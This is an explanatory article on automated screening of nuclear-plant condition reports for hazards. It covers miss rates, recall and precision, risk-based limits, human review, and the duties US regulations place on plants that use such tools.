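# Automated screening of engineering records for hazards: acceptable miss rates and how to verify the results

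## What does an automated screen do, and what counts as a miss?

Automated screening uses software to sort engineering records, such as reports and logs, into those that may describe a hazard and those that probably do not. Nuclear plants, airlines and manufacturers collect these records in large numbers, and most concern minor problems. A screening tool, which may be a simple statistical program or a large language model, flags the records that look serious so that people can concentrate on them. If the tool misses a hazard, the record may go unread, and the plant may learn of the problem only when something breaks. How many misses a plant can accept, and how anyone can measure them without seeing inside the tool, depend first on what the tool is used to decide and what happens to a record afterwards.

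### One report's path through a nuclear plant

US nuclear plants document this kind of sorting unusually well because federal rules require them to do it. Each plant screens, ranks and fixes reported problems through a corrective action program. The requirement comes from Criterion XVI of Appendix B, a 1970 quality assurance rule in the government's online regulations (eCFR, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*). Plants must promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", including failures, malfunctions, defective equipment and departures from requirements. For a significant condition, the plant must also determine the cause, act to prevent a repeat and report the matter to management. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed an optional alternative to Appendix B. Applicants that do not choose it would stay under the existing rule,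 according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

When a technician notices water seeping past the seal around a valve's stem, they file a condition report. Any employee who sees a potential problem can file one and is responsible for doing so, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Models For Automated Screening Of Condition Report*. Most of what the technician enters is free text. The form used at Exelon, a US nuclear operator, has fields for a subject line, a description of the condition, and the actions taken and recommended, according to *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges, 2021). It also includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the matter raises a nuclear safety issue or whether anyone needed medical attention offsite. The operating shift then records whether the equipment still works and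 whether the plant must report the event to the regulator.

The later steps vary between plants, but *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes the usual sequence. The technician's manager checks the report for quality, accuracy and severity. A screening committee then decides whether the condition is adverse to quality, how serious it is, which department owns it and what work it needs. A group of mid-level and senior managers reviews the outcome. Some plants send every report to one central committee, while others let coordinators in each department screen their own. At one plant in EPRI's survey, five or six people met four times a week and, with help from another 20 to 30 colleagues, screened about 9,000 reports a year. This cost $1.01 million a year, or roughly $112 a report.

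The committee's central judgment is harder than it sounds. EPRI defines a condition adverse to quality broadly, as a deviation, deficiency or other condition that could harm health and safety, the environment, the plant's operation or the quality assurance program. Whether a condition meets that definition can depend on details that the report leaves out. Eskom's *KAA 688 Corrective Action Process* (2020), a procedure from the South African power utility, uses a leaking gland as its example in defining a component failure. The leak counts as a failure if the gland needs repacking, but not if it only needs tightening. A technician who writes "gland leaking" may not yet know which repair the gland needs.

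If the committee judges the condition adverse, someone becomes responsible for evaluating and correcting it. If the committee judges it harmless, the report usually drops into the lowest category, which many plants treat as outside the corrective action program. The plant may still tighten the gland as routine maintenance, but nobody has to ask why it leaked. The record stays in the database, and a later reviewer or auditor can still overturn the decision. Under the inspection procedure that the NRC (2026) issued in September, inspectors also evaluate how well a plant identifies, ranks and corrects its problems, and a team visits every three years.

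Automated screening is appealing because there are so many records to review. A typical US nuclear plant may receive 10,000 or more entries a year, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, a summary by the industry's trade association, NEI, of a tool built at Xcel Nuclear. The entries range from a cracked sidewalk to a condition that could make the plant unsafe to operate. One utility in EPRI's survey processes about 20,000 reports a year.

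Other organisations have similar collections of records to search. Airlines collect safety reports from pilots and cabin crew, and maintenance shops keep logs in which mechanics describe faults and repairs in a few abbreviated lines. Analysts who estimate the risk of reactor accidents search event records for "shutdown initiating events", which could start an accident while a reactor is at low power or shut down. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a search in which one program discards most of the irrelevant records and a language model then sorts the rest into four types of event.

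### Four outcomes, and where the line falls

A yes-or-no screen has four possible outcomes for each record. At a hypothetical plant, 400 of the 20,000 records filed each year are hazard records, meaning that a correct and complete review would class them as describing a hazard. The plant's tool flags 3,000 records.

| | Hazard records | Other records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 392 (true positives) | 2,608 (false positives, or false alarms) | 3,000 |
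| Unflagged | 8 (false negatives, or misses) | 16,992 (true negatives) | 17,000 |
| Total | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

The miss rate is the share of hazard records that the tool doesn't flag, here 8 out of 400, or 2%. Recall is the share that it does flag, 392 out of 400, or 98%, so recall and the miss rate always add up to 100%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are hazard records. Here it is 392 out of 3,000, about 13%, so reviewers read between seven and eight flagged records for every hazard record they find. Prevalence is the share of all the plant's records that are hazard records, 400 out of 20,000. That is also 2%, but only by coincidence, because prevalence doesn't depend on the tool.

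All of these figures depend on where a plant draws the line for a hazard. According to EPRI, a corrective action program usually puts 80% of reports in the least serious category, 19% in the middle one and 1% in the most serious. Hazards therefore make up one record in five if the plant counts everything above the lowest category, but only one in a hundred if it counts the top category alone. Failing to flag a report about a worn seal could be a miss under the wide definition and a correct decision under the narrow one. A complete review of the gland report might also involve sending somebody to look at the valve, while the tool has only the words in the report. Before counting misses, a plant therefore has to decide whether the reference answer comes from the text alone or from what engineers found later.

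Many tools produce a score before they give a yes or no. *MIRACLE*, by Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues, describes a program that attaches a confidence score to its prediction of whether a condition report is adverse to quality. A tool can turn such a score into a decision by flagging every record that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold never increases the number of misses, but it leaves people with more flagged records to read. The tool flags nothing when the threshold is at the top of the scale, and when it is at the bottom the tool flags all 20,000 records, which misses no hazards but saves no work and gives a precision of 2%. A miss rate therefore applies to a tool at a particular threshold, and a vendor who quotes one without the number of records flagged has given an incomplete result.

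The word "positive" can mislead because its meaning varies. In the example, it means "possible hazard". Where EPRI's guide discusses the cost of errors, it takes the tool's job to be automating decisions and calls any record that the tool handled wrongly without human help a "false positive". That would include a hazard closed as harmless, but the same guide calls this mistake a "false negative" in its account of one utility's system. The choice of meaning changes the reported figures considerably. If "positive" means "harmless, safe to close", the example tool has a precision of 16,992 out of 17,000, or 99.95%, and a recall of 16,992 out of 19,600, or about 87%, even though the tool and its eight misses are the same. The 99.95% is the share of unflagged records that are harmless, and most of those records would have been harmless under any tool. It is the complement of the elusion rate,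 the share of unflagged records that are hazards.

A figure for how much a screen excludes is similarly incomplete. Xian and colleagues report that their first program can exclude more than 97% of the records that are not shutdown initiating events. This measures the work saved, but someone relying on the program would also want to know how many real events it excluded.

### Why accuracy misleads

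A tool can miss every hazard and still have high accuracy, which is the share of all records classified correctly and the measure most people use first. The example tool classifies 392 hazard records and 16,992 harmless records correctly, so its accuracy is 17,384 out of 20,000, or 86.9%. A tool that never flags anything would be right about all 19,600 harmless records and wrong about all 400 hazard records, giving it an accuracy of 98%.

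Accuracy is misleading here because it counts every error equally. Of the working tool's 2,616 errors, 2,608 are false alarms that take a reviewer some time to read, and eight are missed hazards. All 400 of the empty tool's errors are missed hazards. Alvey and colleagues, presenting a real screening project at an NRC workshop, associated misses with possible regulatory consequences and false alarms with lost efficiency, and they biased their system towards false alarms. In their data, a program like the empty tool could reach 99.8% accuracy by predicting that no report described a system issue. They instead reported the false negative rate, which is another name for the miss rate, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged records that are false alarms.

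The problem is worse when hazards are rare, and they are rare in almost every dataset where anyone has counted them. EPRI found that severity data were about 98% negative and 2% positive, much like the example, and concluded that "measures such as raw accuracy are unusable here". Alvey and colleagues say that reports of conditions adverse to quality made up only 0.1% to 0.2% of their data.

Precision also depends on prevalence, even when the tool behaves identically on each kind of record. The example tool flags 98% of hazard records and about 13.3% of the others. In a collection of 20,000 records with only 40 hazards, a prevalence of 0.2%, it will flag about 39 of the hazards and some 2,660 harmless records. Precision falls from 13% to about 1.5%, and reviewers now read almost 70 flagged records for each hazard, though recall does not change. A plant that borrows a tool from another site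 may therefore find it much more tedious to use, even though it is no worse at finding hazards. Conversely, a developer who tests a tool on a collection in which hazards are artificially common can report a higher precision than any working plant will see.

### What makes a result black-box

A result is black-box when the user can see the answer but cannot inspect the computation that produced it. By contrast, suppose a plant writes a rule that flags any report containing "high-pressure safety injection", the name of an emergency cooling system. EPRI points out that such a rule would flag a report about an operator who arrived late to a training session on that system. The rule is poor, but anybody can read it, see why it produced the false alarm and predict which other reports it will get wrong.

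Tools that learn from past decisions are harder to interpret. A basic method counts how often each word occurs in a report and relates the counts to earlier screening decisions, so a patient engineer could still work out which words raise or lower the result. A neural network turns words into long lists of numbers and combines them using a very large number of learned weights, which need not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise. The user receives a score, such as 7%, with no reasoning to check. The system that Alvey and colleagues presented uses both kinds of method. It computes confidence scores from one-, two- and three-word phrases, then feeds them into a neural network together with the yes-or-no fields, so an engineer who can read the phrase scores still can't follow how the network reaches its final answer.

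Secrecy can prevent inspection just as complexity can. If a supplier does not disclose its model, the customer's staff cannot inspect the calculation, even if the supplier's own engineers could follow it. Some tools return an explanation with their answer. One plant in EPRI's survey sends its reports to a commercial cloud service, which recommends categories and explains the selections. Reviewers can read this explanation, but that is not the same as inspecting the computation.

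A plant can measure the tool's miss rate without knowing how the tool works. It needs only a set of records, the tool's answers, and a reliable judgment of which records describe hazards. That judgment costs the most to obtain, and whether the plant gets it through its normal work depends on what it uses the tool for.

### Adviser, second reader or gatekeeper

A tool can advise a reviewer who still reads every report. *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a classifier to augment the existing manual review at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility. EPRI recommends an advisory stage for any new system, in which the tool fills in its suggestions, staff screen as before, and the plant records every suggestion they change. In the running example, a reviewer would still open the reports on all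 eight missed hazards and could correct each one. However, a suggestion of "not adverse" could sway the reviewer, particularly late in a long list.

When the tool is used as a second reader, the committee screens every record without seeing the tool's answer, and someone rechecks any report that the tool flagged but the committee set aside. A hazard then gets through only if the committee and the tool both miss it. Since people still read every record, the tool's misses leave the plant no worse off than it was without the tool, provided the committee does not read less carefully because it has a backstop.

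The gatekeeper closes records that no person will read. In the workflow that Alvey and colleagues drew up, a report scoring above 80% goes to a committee, one between 50% and 80% goes to a system engineer, and one below 50% gets no further review. The choice of threshold is important because, if the scores were true probabilities, a report scoring 45% would have a 45% chance of mattering, and the plant would close it unread.

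In the running example, a gatekeeper spares the staff 17,000 of 20,000 records, or 85% of their reading, whereas an adviser spares them none and at best makes the reading quicker. That gives a plant a strong incentive to let its tool close records, and a tool introduced as an adviser can become a gatekeeper. The plant with 9,000 reports a year introduced its tool to provide recommendations. Within months its screening group was reviewing by exception, and the plant used the tool to eliminate the pre-screening steps and the group's meeting. EPRI gives the new cost as about $13 a report. The supplier's annual fee of $125,000 alone comes to nearly $14 a report, so the estimate leaves no room for paid human reading.

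Another utility moved more slowly, running its tool in advisory mode from autumn 2019 to summer 2021 before letting any report bypass the screening committee. About 10% of reports bypassed it at first, and later about 20% did. Those reports still went to a management review, where a person might notice a mistake. If a plant removes that review too, the tool is a true gatekeeper.

A miss matters most when the tool is a gatekeeper, because the plant loses its main chance to catch the hazard and to learn that the tool failed. When the tool is an adviser, people correct its mistakes, and the plant can count those corrections every week at no extra cost. When a gatekeeper closes a report, nobody else reviews it. The eight hazard records look the same in the database as the 16,992 harmless ones around them, so a plant with no complaints may have an excellent tool or may not have checked. Unless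 an auditor comes across one of the eight or the equipment fails, the plant can find the misses only by paying people to read a sample of what the tool closed.

The error can also spread, because plants retrain their tools on past decisions and a closed report is treated as a confirmed example of a harmless one. EPRI warns that a tool trained on its own output can become more confident in its mistakes, and advises plants to keep automated decisions out of the training data unless a person has reviewed them. It also suggests rules that send a report to a human reader, whatever its score, if it mentions safety culture or was written by an audit team.

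## How many hazards may a screening tool miss?

The example tool leaves eight hazard records a year in reports that nobody reads. Whether that is too many depends on how much harm those hazards cause. Many missed hazards turn up later, when an operator notices a leaking valve, a routine test fails or a colleague files a second report. Only some of the rest ever hurt anyone. A plant can roughly estimate the chance that a missed hazard stays hidden and the chance that a hidden hazard hurts someone, then calculate how many misses it can allow for the level of harm it will accept.

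### From a risk target to a miss rate

The number of serious events a plant should expect each year from missed records is a product of five quantities:

expected serious events a year = records × prevalence × miss rate × chance that later checks fail × chance of harm

For the example plant, the first two multiply to 400 hazards a year. Suppose, for illustration, that later checks fail to catch 5% of the hazards the tool misses, and that 1% of those lead to a serious event, such as a bad injury or the loss of a safety system when the plant needs it. If the tool missed all 400 hazards, 20 would get past the later checks and cause an average of 0.2 serious events a year, or one every five years. To meet a target of 0.001 serious events a year, the tool may miss at most 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5% of hazards, or two a year. The example tool misses 2%, or eight a year, which would cause an average of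 0.004 serious events a year, four times the target.

No calculation can supply the target, so people have to choose it. A company with 50 plants would expect an event every 20 years even if each plant averaged only one in a thousand years. In its guide, EPRI advises plants to discuss the acceptable level of risk deliberately at each stage of adopting a tool, and it expects the answer to change as the system matures.

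The allowance moves a long way when the inputs change. Each row below alters one of them and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Allowed miss rate | Allowed misses a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2 |
| Prevalence of 20% (4,000 hazards) | 0.05% | 2 |
| Later checks fail 1% of the time | 2.5% | 10 |
| No later checks at all | 0.025% | 1 every 10 years |
| Chance of harm of 0.1% | 5% | 20 |
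| Chance of harm of 10% | 0.05% | 1 every 5 years |
| Target of 0.0001 events a year | 0.05% | 1 every 5 years |

Changing the prevalence of hazards changes the permitted miss rate but not the permitted number of misses. Each miss has a 5% × 1% chance, or one in 2,000, of leading to a serious event, so the target allows only two misses however many hazards the tool catches. A plant that widens its definition of a hazard to include every worn seal therefore needs a much lower miss rate, unless it also lowers its estimate of the chance of harm. It should lower that estimate, because most of the added records describe minor defects.

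Improving the later checks can help as much as improving the tool. If the plant cuts the checks' failure rate from 5% to 1%, the tool's allowed miss rate rises to 2.5% and the existing tool passes. Removing the checks lowers the allowed miss rate, and a plant may be doing this if it lets its tool close reports with no further review. Operators' rounds and equipment tests would still catch some hazards, but the 5% failure rate would no longer apply.

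The chance that later checks fail and the chance of harm are both hard to measure. If each true value could be as much as three times higher or lower than its estimate, the permitted miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 4.5%, and the example tool could be comfortably inside the limit or far outside it. With inputs this uncertain, the calculation is more useful for deciding which number to investigate than for certifying a tool.

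The 5% failure rate for later checks also has to hold for the hazards that the tool missed, which may be harder to catch than hazards in general. A report that says only "gland leaking" gives a human reader as little to go on as it gave the tool. The tool can also weaken the checks that follow it. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation on AI in nuclear safety review, describes reviewers who fail to act because the system gave no prompt. They take the lack of a prompt as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system simply couldn't detect the problem. Stein argues that an aid with 95% accuracy does the most damage after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. If a "harmless" label raised the failure rate of later checks from 5% to 20%, the number of misses allowed would fall from two a year to one every two years.

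### Separate limits for minor and severe hazards

The earlier calculation gives every hazard the same chance of causing harm, whether it is a loose handrail or a cracked coolant pipe. EPRI's usual split puts 19% of reports in the middle category of severity and 1% in the top one. At that 19-to-1 ratio, 380 of the plant's 400 hazards would be minor and 20 severe. Suppose that a minor hazard that gets past the later checks has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious event, and a severe one has an 18% chance. The average is still about 1%, so the calculation still allows two misses a year. But the expected number of serious events is 0.0001 if both missed hazards are minor, a tenth of the plant's target, and 0.018 if both are severe, 18 times the target.

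The plant can avoid this by dividing the target between the classes. Giving each class half produces these limits:

| | Hazards a year | Allowed miss rate | Allowed misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 380 | 2.6% | 10 a year |
| Severe | 20 | 0.28% | 1 every 18 years |

A tool that misses 2% of both classes now meets the limit for minor hazards but exceeds the one for severe hazards, because it would miss 0.4 severe hazards a year, about seven times the limit. Instead of splitting the target equally, the plant could give severe hazards a larger share and tighten the limit for minor ones, but even the whole target would allow only one severe miss every nine years.

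Some utilities already tolerate different amounts of error for different decisions. The utility in EPRI's survey that handles about 20,000 reports a year has fully automated the assignment of trend codes, the labels that help staff spot recurring problems, since mid-2019. It has been far slower to automate severity judgments because closing an adverse condition as harmless would be "extremely detrimental to the project". EPRI gives the accuracy of the severity field as 100% among the reports that now skip manual screening. A single pass mark for the whole report would count a wrong trend code the same as a wrong severity judgment. A tool that fills in each field with 95% accuracy gets every field right in about 86% of reports if it handles three fields, and in about 60% if it handles ten. Many of those errors may only send a report to the wrong maintenance team.

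Strict limits for severe hazards are hard to test because there are so few examples. At another utility in the survey, the three most serious categories together made up less than 1% of some 410,000 reports. If the example plant has 20 severe hazards a year, a tool that meets the limit would miss an average of 0.06 a year, and one that is ten times worse would miss 0.6. Either tool could easily go a year without a miss.

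### Near-perfect recall, human recall or lowest cost

Engineers and software researchers have other ways to decide how good a tool must be when a plant has no risk target or doesn't trust its estimates enough to use one. The most demanding is to require recall close to 100%. If recall is lower, the missed hazards could be anywhere among the records the tool set aside, and finding them means reading all of those records. A tool that leaves people to do that reading may be useless for a system on which lives depend.

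*Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?* (Berry, 2026) starts from this ideal. Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, studies what he calls "hairy" tasks, which people can do fairly easily on a small scale but not on a large one, and for which no algorithm guarantees the right answer. His main examples come from requirements engineering, the work of specifying what a computer system must do, and include searching long documents for ambiguities. Screening condition reports is a similar task. Berry wants developers to aim for 100% recall on critical tasks and to give up a good deal of precision to achieve it.

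His test for using a tool is more lenient. Few published tools for such tasks reach 100% recall, and people seldom do either, so he compares a tool's recall with what an average expert achieves by hand, which is 85% in his worked scenario. Any tool above that figure is welcome. If a tool falls too far below it, people have to do the task themselves, and the acceptable shortfall depends on how critical the task is.

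EPRI makes a similar comparison from the plant's perspective. It says some stakeholders refuse to automate anything if there is a risk of getting a single report wrong, and it calls this expectation unrealistic because people make mistakes too. Its benchmark, which it says is anecdotal, is that manual processes are 95% to 99% accurate on most decisions. That range can't serve as a limit on misses, because a process that is 99% accurate on 20,000 reports makes 200 errors, and if all of them were missed hazards, it would miss half of the plant's 400. Comparing the tool with people requires the human miss rate on hazards, measured on the same records.

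A tool that misses fewer hazards than people do isn't necessarily safe enough. Suppose the plant's committee misses 5% of hazards, or 20 a year. A tool that misses eight a year would be a clear improvement, but the illustrative target allows only two. A decade without a serious event wouldn't show that 20 misses a year is acceptable. At one serious event per 2,000 misses, 20 misses a year would cause one about once a century, so most decades would pass without one even if the risk were too high.

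Human error also makes near-perfect recall hard to confirm. EPRI points out that when a tool must be about as accurate as manual screening, or more accurate, reviewers struggle to tell whether a disagreement is the tool's mistake or their own. To enforce a 0.5% limit, a plant needs to check the tool against judgments made more carefully than those in its ordinary screening.

The third approach sets no limit on misses in advance. It asks when letting the tool decide costs less than paying a person to do so. In EPRI's example, automating a report correctly saves $100 and automating one wrongly costs $2,400. The two balance at a confidence of

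$2,400 ÷ ($2,400 + $100) = 96%.

For 100 reports screened at 96% confidence, 96 correct decisions save $9,600 and four wrong ones cost $9,600, so the plant breaks even. At 95% confidence, the savings are $9,500 and the errors cost $12,000, so the plant loses $2,500 by automating the decisions.

For a tool that closes harmless reports, EPRI's "false positive" (the $2,400 error) is a missed hazard. EPRI's "false negative" is a report that the tool would have closed correctly but passed to a person, so it resembles a false alarm. The rule requires 96% confidence that a report is harmless, so the tool can close a report with up to a 4% chance of describing a hazard.

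This rule is far too loose for the example plant. A report picked at random has only a 2% chance of describing a hazard, so the plant could close all 20,000 unread and still save money. The 19,600 correct closures would save $1.96 million, and the 400 missed hazards would cost $960,000. The $2,400 cost per missed hazard is an assumption chosen to show the method, and EPRI notes that such estimates usually count only direct costs, such as reclassifying the report and misdirecting work. EPRI also lists equipment failures, repeat events and lost regulatory trust as consequences, but these are hard to price.

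If a wrong closure costs $1 million, the threshold becomes $1,000,000 ÷ $1,000,100, or 99.99%. The tool may then close a report only when the chance of a hazard is below about one in 10,000, instead of one in 25. The $1 million is the average cost of a miss, not the cost of a serious accident. If one miss in 2,000 leads to a serious accident, an average of $1 million per miss means each accident costs $2 billion, while an average of $2,400 means each costs $4.8 million.

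Minimizing cost and meeting a fixed risk target can therefore lead to different decisions. If the number of reports doubles, the cost rule permits twice as many misses, because each closure is still expected to save more than it costs, but the risk target still allows only two. The cost rule also relies on accurate confidence scores, which EPRI warns are almost always miscalibrated. EPRI recommends starting with very high thresholds and lowering them slowly, partly because one conspicuous mistake could destroy trust in a system that saves money overall.

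### The price of higher recall

A plant that wants fewer misses usually has to lower the tool's threshold and read more flagged reports. Developers often resist this because precision falls, and a precision of 5% looks terrible in a results table. Berry thinks the fear is misplaced, since what matters to reviewers is how much they have to read. He derives that from figures most evaluations already contain:

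share of records flagged = prevalence × recall ÷ precision

The number of hazards the tool found equals precision times the number of flagged records, and also recall times the total number of hazards. Setting these two products equal and dividing by the total number of records gives the formula. For the example tool, 2% × 98% ÷ 13.07% is 15%, which matches the 3,000 flagged records out of 20,000.

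When hazards are rare, a screening tool can have low precision and still spare reviewers most of the reading. If 10% of records describe hazards and the tool finds all of them with 50% precision, reviewers read 20% of the records. If only 1% describe hazards and the tool again finds all of them, reviewers read the same 20% at a precision of 5%. They then discard 19 of every 20 flagged records, which is tedious, but they never open the other 80% of the collection.

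A plant can also run the calculation in reverse. It asks reviewers what share of the reports they will read, then divides the prevalence by that share to find the lowest precision it can accept at full recall. If the example plant's staff will read 3,000 of the 20,000 reports, precision can fall to 13.3%, and if they will read 10,000, it can fall to 4%.

Berry mainly criticizes the F1 score, a common measure that weights recall and precision equally. He imagines one tool with 100% recall and 50% precision, and another with 90% recall and 70% precision. Their F1 scores are about 67% and 79%, so a developer would normally choose the second. At a prevalence of 10%, people would have to read 20% of the records with the first tool and 12.9% with the second. Berry considers the extra 7.1% worth reading to find the remaining tenth of the hazards. At the example plant, where prevalence is lower,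 the first tool would flag 800 reports and the second about 514. Reading the additional 286 would uncover 40 more hazards, or about one for every seven reports.

He also suggests weighting recall according to prevalence. Someone who searches by hand at 10% prevalence reads ten records for each hazard, so a weight of ten is a reasonable start. With that weight, the first tool gets 99% and the second 90% on the standard weighted version of the score, which reverses their ranking.

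The formula is an accounting identity, so a plant can't use it to determine whether a tool with the desired recall and precision exists. To reduce its misses from eight to two, the example tool would have to find 398 of the 400 hazards. That might mean flagging another 3,000 reports, or 15,000 if the last few hazards have very low scores. The plant can find out only by looking at the scores the tool gives to known hazards. Berry checks his formula against published results for a system that searched for links between software requirements and design elements. The system found 97.1% of the 361 true links among 51,700 possible pairs, at a precision of 1.5%, but it flagged 42.8% of the pairs, leaving people with more than 22,000 to check.

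One plant in EPRI's survey spent $112 a report on screening. At that rate, reading 3,000 extra reports would cost $336,000 a year. If that were enough to find the six additional hazards, each would cost $56,000 to find, which is poor value if a miss costs $2,400 and excellent value if it costs $1 million. Reviewers can also miss hazards that the tool flags. Berry notes that people who check flagged items almost always discard a few genuine ones. If they wrongly reject 2% of the 392 hazards that the example tool flags, the plant misses about eight more, which doubles its total to 16.

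### Rare catastrophes and clusters of misses

An average of two misses a year could mean two unrelated misses every year, or none for nine years and then 20 from a single cause in the tenth. Each miss is much more likely to cause harm in the second pattern, because misses that share a cause may concern the same kind of equipment. Suppose a supplier changes the material of a seal, and technicians describe the early leaks in a phrase the tool doesn't flag. A plant with a backup pump still has a working pump if the tool misses the defect in one, but it may have none if the tool misses the defect in both.

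Evidence from another field suggests that language models miss errors in clusters. For *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, presented in November 2026, Ribes, Szende and colleagues planted 72 errors in a spreadsheet model of cancer treatment with about 91,000 formula cells. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose language model, to review copies containing one error each, three times per copy. It found 58 errors, or 81%, in at least two of the three rounds. The 14 it missed were "systematic, not random", and in each case the altered cell held a valid formula that produced a believable number.

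Repeating the review helped only a little. Counting an error as found if the model detected it in any round raised the total to 64, and the result was the same in all three rounds for 59 of the 72 errors. The miss rate also depended on how the researchers presented the material. When they put all 72 errors into one workbook, the model found only 33 (46%) in a majority of rounds. A spreadsheet is very different from a batch of condition reports, and the researchers used plain prompts with no tuning. Still, a plant that tests its tool on isolated reports has some reason to test it again on the batches it will process.

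The usual way to address worries about average miss rates is to set limits by severity and require people to read any report that could involve a catastrophic hazard. EPRI expects plants to keep screening their most critical reports by hand, because these are complex and have few precedents in the training data. It suggests that some plants will use the time saved by automation to discuss these reports. Human review prevents the worst misses only if the plant can recognise a critical report before the tool has judged it. A rule that searches for alarming words will miss a severe hazard that a technician described mildly, and the tool may well miss it for the same reason. Rules based on the equipment number or the safety system involved depend less on the wording.

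Human reviewers also miss hazards. Suppose a rule sends every report on safety equipment to people, and these reports contain 18 of the 20 severe hazards each year. The tool screens for the other two and misses 2% of them, or 0.04 a year on average. If the reviewers miss 1% of their 18, that adds 0.18. The total of 0.22 is about half of the 0.4 the tool would miss alone, but four times the limit of one miss every 18 years.

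The plant can lower the expected total by having people and the tool each screen those 18 and sending any disagreement to a second reviewer. If their mistakes were unrelated and the second reviewer resolved every disagreement correctly, the expected total would drop to about 0.044 a year, just inside the limit. That calculation fails if a mildly worded report misleads both the people and the tool, so the plant gains most from a check that doesn't rely on the text, such as an equipment inspection.

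### The open question in nuclear risk models

Engineers can estimate some chances of harm from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that calculates how likely combinations of failures are to cause an accident. AI may come to review those models too. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024), researchers at the French utility EDF, considered how that might work there. They tested Microsoft Copilot on fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to failures of its parts. The system had three components and needed two of them to work. Copilot found no error in a tree that omitted one of the three possible pairs. When they changed the description from "two out of three" to "any two out of three", it identified the missing pair.

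According to a note in the paper, newer models no longer showed that weakness and answered all the examples correctly on the first attempt. But Rychkov and colleagues left three questions open: what minimum detection rate would make an AI reviewer worthwhile, how many false alarms are acceptable, and how to judge a risk model once engineers have fixed every error the AI detected.

The required detection rate depends on whether the AI adds to the human review or replaces part of it. If a team reviews the model as thoroughly as before, even a low detection rate is useful, since any error the AI finds is a gain. If the AI takes over some of the team's work, it must find errors at least as well as the people it replaces, or meet a limit based on the harm an undetected error could do. False alarms may be a smaller problem here than in screening. In the study by Ribes and colleagues, a typical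 review flagged eight cells out of about 91,000. Roughly nine in ten of those flags must have pointed to something other than the planted error, but eight cells take little time to check.

Later work has made detection easier to measure. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-generated fault trees with reference trees using minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that would bring the system down. Recall is the share of the reference tree's combinations that the generated tree reproduces exactly. This comparison works even though two experts can draw the same logic in different ways. It doesn't provide a minimum acceptable recall, and it gives likely and nearly impossible combinations equal weight, so a reviewer would still need to check which ones were missing.

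After engineers fix every detected error in a model, the number of errors left depends on the reviewer's recall, which can't be worked out from the repairs. The expected number remaining is the number found, multiplied by the miss rate and divided by recall. If an AI reviewer finds 58 errors, about 14 remain if its recall is 81%, and about 68 remain if its recall is 46%. The model would look equally clean in both cases, and running the same reviewer again might find very little in either.

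## Do safety standards or regulators set a maximum miss rate?

Neither the US nuclear rules nor the main standards for safety-related software set a maximum miss rate for tools that screen records. A plant that wants a limit has to derive one from its own risk target, as in the earlier calculation. Under the rules, the plant keeps certain duties whatever tool it uses, and the standards explain how to decide what evidence a tool needs before anyone relies on it. One family of standards also contains failure probabilities for equipment that breaks at random, which could be mistaken for miss-rate limits.

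### The duty to find problems stays with the plant

Criterion XVI requires US nuclear plants to identify and correct conditions adverse to quality promptly. It sets no maximum miss rate and makes no allowance for conditions that a reasonable process would miss. The plant must establish "measures" that assure prompt identification, so it could argue that one missed report doesn't prove the measures inadequate. In practice, though, inspectors often cite a company for failing to identify or correct one particular condition. NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists inspections of suppliers and new-reactor projects that produced Criterion XVI findings, including one at Energy Steel and Supply Company in Michigan in August 2024. A low average miss rate would be a weak defence for a plant that missed a cracked coolant pipe, even if it missed nothing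 else.

Under Criterion I in the eCFR text, a plant may delegate quality assurance work to contractors but "shall retain responsibility" for the program. The plant is therefore still accountable to the NRC if a commercial cloud service it uses marks a serious report as harmless. Criterion VII also requires the plant to assess how well its suppliers control quality, at intervals that suit the importance and complexity of what they supply.

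Criterion V comes closest to requiring a number. It requires procedures for activities that affect quality to include "appropriate quantitative or qualitative acceptance criteria". A plant could therefore state in its screening procedure that the tool may miss no more than 0.5% of hazards, and it would then have to follow that procedure. It could also choose a criterion without a number. Criterion II scales the required control to an item's importance to safety, which supports a tighter limit for severe hazards than for minor ones.

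*Appendix B to Part 50* (CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, as of August 2026) also requires periodic audits of the quality program's effectiveness. Under Criterion XVIII, the auditors must be trained and have no direct responsibility for the area they audit, so the manager who runs the screening tool would be the wrong person to audit the reports it closed. The criterion doesn't specify how many reports the auditors should read.

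The latest amendment to Appendix B dates from 30 March 2026. In July, the NRC proposed an optional alternative with performance-based criteria and a graded approach to equipment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The alternative would also remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate", so a plant that now relies on the NRC's inspections of a supplier might have to gather more of that evidence itself. It was not yet final in late October. The NRC proposed it under Executive Order 14300. The first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC finalized under that order was a separate rule on the use of government test data, according to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026).

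### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

The NRC has mostly fitted AI into its existing rules. In June 2023 it began checking whether its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides could accommodate AI. It published the results in October 2024 and describes the existing rules and guides as "generally sufficient", with some areas that need clarification or further guidance.

The Southwest Research Institute, whose report informed the NRC's work, found 71 guides with potential gaps, according to Nuclear Engineering International. One of its eight categories covers wording that implies a person performs a task. Such wording could be a problem for a plant that lets software close reports, even if the software misses fewer hazards than the people it replaced.

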